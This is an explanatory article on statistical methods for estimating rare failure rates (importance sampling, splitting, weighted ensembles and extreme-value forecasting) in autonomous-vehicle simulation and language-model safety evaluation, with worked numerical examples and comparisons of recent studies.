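When failures are rare, weighting situations by the wrong shares can cause very large errors. Suppose a car fails in 1% of sudden cut-ins, which make up 0.1% of real situations, and in one in a million of the rest. Its overall failure rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. Giving the two categories equal weight would produce an estimate of 0.5%, about 450 times too high. Rare situations are the hardest to weight, because even long road records contain few of them.

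Choosing difficult scenarios does not always find faults faster than ordinary driving. Imagine a single fault that affects one in 10,000 real situations, all within one of 100 categories. With 10,000 random situations, the chance of missing it is 37%. If testers instead run 100 scenarios in every category, the result depends on how common the affected category is:

| Affected category's share of real driving | Chance that a scenario in it fails | Chance of missing the fault in 100 scenarios |
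|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 90% |

Scenario testing works better than road testing when the affected category is rare, because it tests that category far more often than driving would. When the category is common, most of the tests cover categories without the fault. Faults also differ in importance. Zhao and colleagues point out that fixing several faults that would each cause a failure once in 5,000 years may improve safety less than fixing one that appears every five years.

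### From simulated to real failure rates

A failure rate estimated in simulation can also be wrong because the simulator differs from the road. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator only if its estimated failure rate is probably close to the one from real driving. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points. The first simulator reaches 83%, and doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91%. An improved simulator, with a near-miss rate of 2.9%, just passes.

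The testers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98%. That precision applies only to the simulator. The allowed difference between simulator and road is two percentage points, about 14 times the interval's half-width, and the road data alone are compatible with rates from about 1.8% to 5%. An inaccurate simulator also gets several chances to pass when the testers adjust it and check it again.

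Checking a simulator against road results has little power when failures are rare. If a car fails in one in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road scenarios will contain no failures 95% of the time, and a simulator that never produces a failure would then seem to match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the case for a simulator must also include evidence about its physics and how its developers built it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and found none that could fully replace it.

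Simulated tests also tend to have far fewer independent scenes than runs. Suppose developers turn 25 recorded road scenes into 5,000 variants, 200 from each, and the car never fails. Treating the variants as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.06% on the failure rate. If the recorded scenes are a random sample of the situations the car will meet, counting only those 25 gives a bound of 11%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.19, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 129 independent ones. Methods that steer a simulator towards failures can make better use of each run, but they too need new recorded scenes to cover situations that the first 25 do not represent.

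## Sampling methods for failures too rare to observe directly

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If an agent fails once in a million rollouts, that takes about 100 million independent rollouts, or 190 years of simulation at a minute each. A test with far fewer than a million rollouts will probably have no failures and give only an upper bound on the rate.

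Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting samples more from runs that are already heading towards failure, without changing the agent or its environment. Both methods can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed, but they can also produce a wrong estimate with a narrow error bar.

### Importance sampling

1. Change the agent or its environment so that it fails more often. Statisticians call the changed version the proposal.
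2. Run the proposal $n$ times and record which rollouts fail.
3. Give each failed rollout a weight, the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of that exact rollout under the original conditions divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights of the failed rollouts and divide by $n$.

Suppose 1% of real trips are on icy roads, but the simulator puts ice on half of them. A crash on ice then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02 of a crash, and a crash on a dry road counts as 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight, the estimate is

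$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

It is unbiased if the proposal can produce every failure that the original conditions can. For independent rollouts, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p\,(\bar w - p)}{n}$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight of the failures that would occur under the original conditions. In plain rollouts every weight is 1, which gives the usual $p(1-p)/n$. Now suppose the true rate is one in a million and the proposal makes every kind of failure 200,000 times as likely. It fails in 20% of rollouts, each failure has a weight of 0.000005, and 400 rollouts are enough for a relative standard error of 10%.

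That is the ideal case, because all the weights are equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into one part that shrinks as the proposal fails more often and another that grows as the weights become more uneven. Analysts usually check for uneven weights by calculating an effective sample size, here the number of equally weighted failures that would be as informative:

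$$n_w = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\,y_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2\,y_i}$$

For 100 failures with equal weights, $n_w$ is 100. If one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, $n_w$ falls to about 4, and the relative standard error rises from about 10% to 50%.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

An agent can fail in two ways, each with probability 0.0001, so its true failure rate is 0.0002. A proposal distribution produces the first kind of failure in half of its rollouts but the second in only one of every 100,000. The importance weights are 0.0002 for the first kind and 10 for the second.

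In 90% of tests with 10,000 rollouts, the second kind of failure never appears. The test then has about 5,000 failures, all with the same weight, so the effective sample size is also about 5,000. The estimate is 0.0001, which is half the true rate. It looks accurate because the effective sample size is large and the 95% interval is narrow, at about 0.000098 to 0.000102.

In most of the other tests, the second kind appears once. That rollout adds 0.001 and raises the estimate to 0.0011, more than five times the true rate. The effective sample size drops to about 1.2, so the analyst can at least see that something is wrong. The estimates are unbiased, but this only means that they average out to the correct 0.0002 over many tests. Their variance is five times that of estimates from plain rollouts, so the testers would have done better to use plain rollouts.

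Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show whether a proposal covers failures nobody has seen. In tests of a model that writes code, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that reweighted estimates could fall far below or far above the directly sampled rate. In one task, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 0.012%, from 21 failures. The reweighted estimate was only 1.3% of that rate, with an interval of 0.8% to 2%, because the altered model had written none of the failing programs seen in direct sampling. In another task, a single occurrence of one rare failure raised the estimate to 11 times the direct rate.

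A common precaution is to draw some of the rollouts from the original agent, which limits how large a weight can get. If half of the 10,000 rollouts in the invented example came from the original agent, no weight could exceed 2, but the second kind of failure would still be missing from 58% of tests. A safer check is to use several very different proposals and see whether they produce the same kinds of failure.

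### Splitting

Splitting needs a measure of how close a rollout is to failure, such as the distance between two cars. The tester divides this scale into levels, and the probability of failure is the product of the chances of getting from each level to the next:

$$p = P(L_1)\,P(L_2\mid L_1)\cdots P(\text{failure}\mid L_{K-1})$$

If a rollout must pass through six levels to fail, and has a 10% chance of reaching each level from the one before, the failure rate is one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 rollouts, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, and copies them to make 1,000 again. Each copy continues with fresh randomness. The tester repeats this for each level, then multiplies the six observed proportions to estimate the failure rate. In the ideal case, these 6,000 partial rollouts give a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million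 rollouts to match that.

This version is called fixed effort. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also describes RESTART, which merges copies when they fall back below a level, and notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the levels are. Every version requires saving a rollout partway through and restarting it from that point, which is easy in many simulators but hard with a real robot.

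*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies a related method to text. The model starts, say, 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001. At set points, the method sorts the unfinished responses into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies or drops responses so that each bin holds the same number. With four bins, four responses in the riskiest bin would become 250 copies that share the four responses' combined weight of 0.004. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the responses that end in failure. This estimate is unbiased however the bins are chosen, but bad bins make it very noisy.

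Copies share everything that happened before the split, so their outcomes are correlated. Suppose a robot drops its load only after gripping it at a bad angle, which happens in one rollout in 1,000, and the measure of progress cannot detect the bad grip until later. If each test starts with 1,000 rollouts, 37% of tests will have no bad grips, another 37% will have one, and the rest will have two or more. A test with one bad grip may end with hundreds of failures, all descended from that rollout. An error bar that treats those failures as independent would be far too narrow, because the estimate depends mainly on the initial number of bad grips.

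The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure from scratch with new seeds and, if the target is a population of scenes, new scenes. With $R$ repeats, the standard error is the standard deviation of the $R$ estimates divided by $\sqrt R$. However, the repeats can agree with one another because they have all missed the same rare cause of failure. If the bad grip occurred once in 100,000 rollouts, 20 repeats with 1,000 starting rollouts each would have an 82% chance of all missing it.

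### Driving simulators

O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) applied importance sampling to simulated highway driving and reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over plain simulation. Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to challenge the car under test and reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also changes the other drivers' behaviour and leaves the tested car unchanged. For each manoeuvre another driver might make, the method multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. It then makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for only the most threatening driver, while the others drive normally. The weight is the natural probability of that driver's action divided by its changed probability, multiplied across all time steps.

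The method estimates the chance of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the tested car. So it does not make situations more common if a human would handle them easily but the car's software would fail, and a short test could miss them.

The same team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). About 3,500 simulated laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a small roundabout, and the developers then fixed the fault.

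To check the simulator, the team compared its ordinary traffic with police records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. However, the team had adjusted the simulated drivers' errors to match crash statistics, which partly explains the close agreement. The comparison also doesn't test whether importance sampling gave the right answer for Autoware.

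*Part II* describes the speed-up only as "orders of magnitude" and cites earlier work for it. A direct check would have been feasible, since about 33,000 miles of plain simulation should produce 100 crashes at the estimated rate. The estimate covers only one route and leaves out crashes caused by faulty perception, because the software received the true positions of other road users.

### Language models

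Importance sampling suits language models because they give an exact probability for every token they produce, so the weights are easy to calculate. If an agent uses tools and only the model is altered, the probabilities of the tools' outputs cancel out of the weights.

Long rollouts are a problem, though, because each rollout's weight is the product of one ratio per token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the effective sample size is about 37% of the actual sample size. After 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 10, and a few rollouts have nearly all the total weight.

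In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. To limit the importance weights, they blend the altered model with the original or switch back to the original partway through a response. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model with a signal that rewards progress towards the failure, so they don't need examples of the failure.

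Reichherzer and colleagues start with two versions of a model, one from before and one from after the training that made a failure rarer. They create a series of models that reverse this change by increasing amounts, measure the failure rate in the models where it is high, and extrapolate in a straight line back to the original models. This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes steadily along the series. They use the reweighted estimate only as a cross-check.

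*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the numbers inside a network rather than to text. In the paper's tests, the model always picks its most probable next token, and the randomness comes from the input.

| Study | Models | True rates | Source of the true rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 | About 1 in 10,000 and above | 10,000 plain samples per request | Matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
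| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Down to 1 in a billion | Mostly the model's own token probabilities | Typically within a factor of 15 in 95% of estimates, for GPT-2 rates below 1 in 10 million |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Down to a few in 100,000 | Direct counts of at least five failures | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Liu, Didier and colleagues | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 on one story prompt; 0.25% to 3.8% for Llama | About a million plain samples for the story; 10,000 for Llama | Best average within 1% for the story; 14% to 26% off for Llama |
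| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with one, two or four layers | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 billion random inputs | Ranking of methods depends on the penalty for underestimates |

The true rates in the table are themselves uncertain. One harmful answer in 10,000 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so Angell and colleagues' comparison is a weak check on their rarest cases. A rate of one in a billion would produce only about four events in Parulekar and Liu's 4.3 billion inputs.

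In the weighted ensemble study, plain sampling from the story prompt produced 13 failures in about a million samples, a rate of 1.24 per 100,000 with an interval of 0.7 to 2.1. One of the better versions of the weighted ensemble method gave an average estimate of 1.29 per 100,000 over 40 independent repeats, but single runs had a standard deviation of 2.0. The average therefore has a standard error of about 0.3, so its agreement with the plain sampling rate to within a few percent is partly luck. Plain sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples to match that version's precision. The method was less precise than plain sampling when its bins depended only on how harmful the unfinished text already looked.

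Liu, Didier and colleagues also widened the definition of failure after the test, which raised the true rate on another story prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Reusing samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate of 12.1 per 100,000, because the altered model had mostly produced the old kind of failure. The weighted ensemble estimates ranged from 28.5 to 33.0.

Yang and colleagues have the most precise true rates, but for simple events, such as whether a chosen token appears in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. For 50-token texts and rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Plain sampling took about 950 times as much compute as their method, even counting the training of the altered model. Their method is a poor choice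 for common events. For one that occurred in 0.26% of texts, it took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling.

### Scoring the estimates

Ordinary squared error is a bad way to compare these methods. Suppose the true rate is one in a billion and each test has 128 samples. Plain sampling almost always gives zero, but when it does find a failure, the estimate is millions of times too high. A useless method that always returns zero has a mean squared error nearly eight million times smaller.

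Yang and colleagues instead measure how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the truth, and report the value that 95% of estimates stay within. An estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite at zero:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. When $\alpha$ is about 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low get similar penalties. Larger values penalize underestimates more. In the paper's tests, splitting beat or tied with the best alternative when the penalties were similar. With $\alpha=2$, a method that tends to overestimate did best. Someone deciding whether an agent is safe enough to release may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while someone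 choosing which of many possible faults to investigate may prefer splitting.

### One prompt or a population of tasks

Most of the language model studies estimate the chance of a rare output on one fixed prompt, not the failure rate over a population of tasks. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor predictor of the risk for another.

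Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time on one task in 1,000 and never fails on the others. The population failure rate is then one in 100,000. A test of 100 random tasks has about a 90% chance of including no risky task, in which case no method of sampling within those tasks can reveal the failures. Importance sampling over the model's outputs reduces only the within-task part of the variance, as do extra rollouts on the same tasks.

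Testers can also use importance sampling to choose scenes, which reduces the part of the error that comes from that choice. In an earlier example, 5% of scenes were bad, with a failure rate of 30%, and the rest had a failure rate of 0.5%. Twenty random scenes with 20 rollouts each give a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If testers can recognise bad scenes beforehand, they can run ten scenes of each kind and weight the results by 0.1 for bad scenes and 1.9 for the rest. The standard error falls to 0.5 points with the same 400 rollouts. Testers need to know that bad scenes make up 5% of the population, and a kind of bad scene that nobody recognises would remain as rare as before.

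### Extrapolating from the largest observed risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast the riskiest query among many more than they can test. For each test query they measure the probability $p_i$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be far too small to appear in a single response. They convert it to a score, $\psi_i = -\ln(-\ln p_i)$, and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top scores lie near a straight line:

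$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n)+b$$

where $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extend the line to larger $n$.

For example, suppose the fitted line predicts that one query in 100 has a risk above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.1%. Along this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$, so one query in 10,000 is forecast to have a risk above 0.6%, and one in 100,000 a risk above 2%.

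Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on two Claude models and their base versions, with requests for information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific text, which the researchers could compute directly from the model instead of estimating each tiny risk from samples.

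The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries, and that the line continues beyond the observed scores. Testers can check the second assumption only up to the number of queries they can run. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to an unusual type that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of this type, and testers then could not tell from the ten highest scores that it exists. Among 100,000 deployment queries, there is an 86% chance of at least one.
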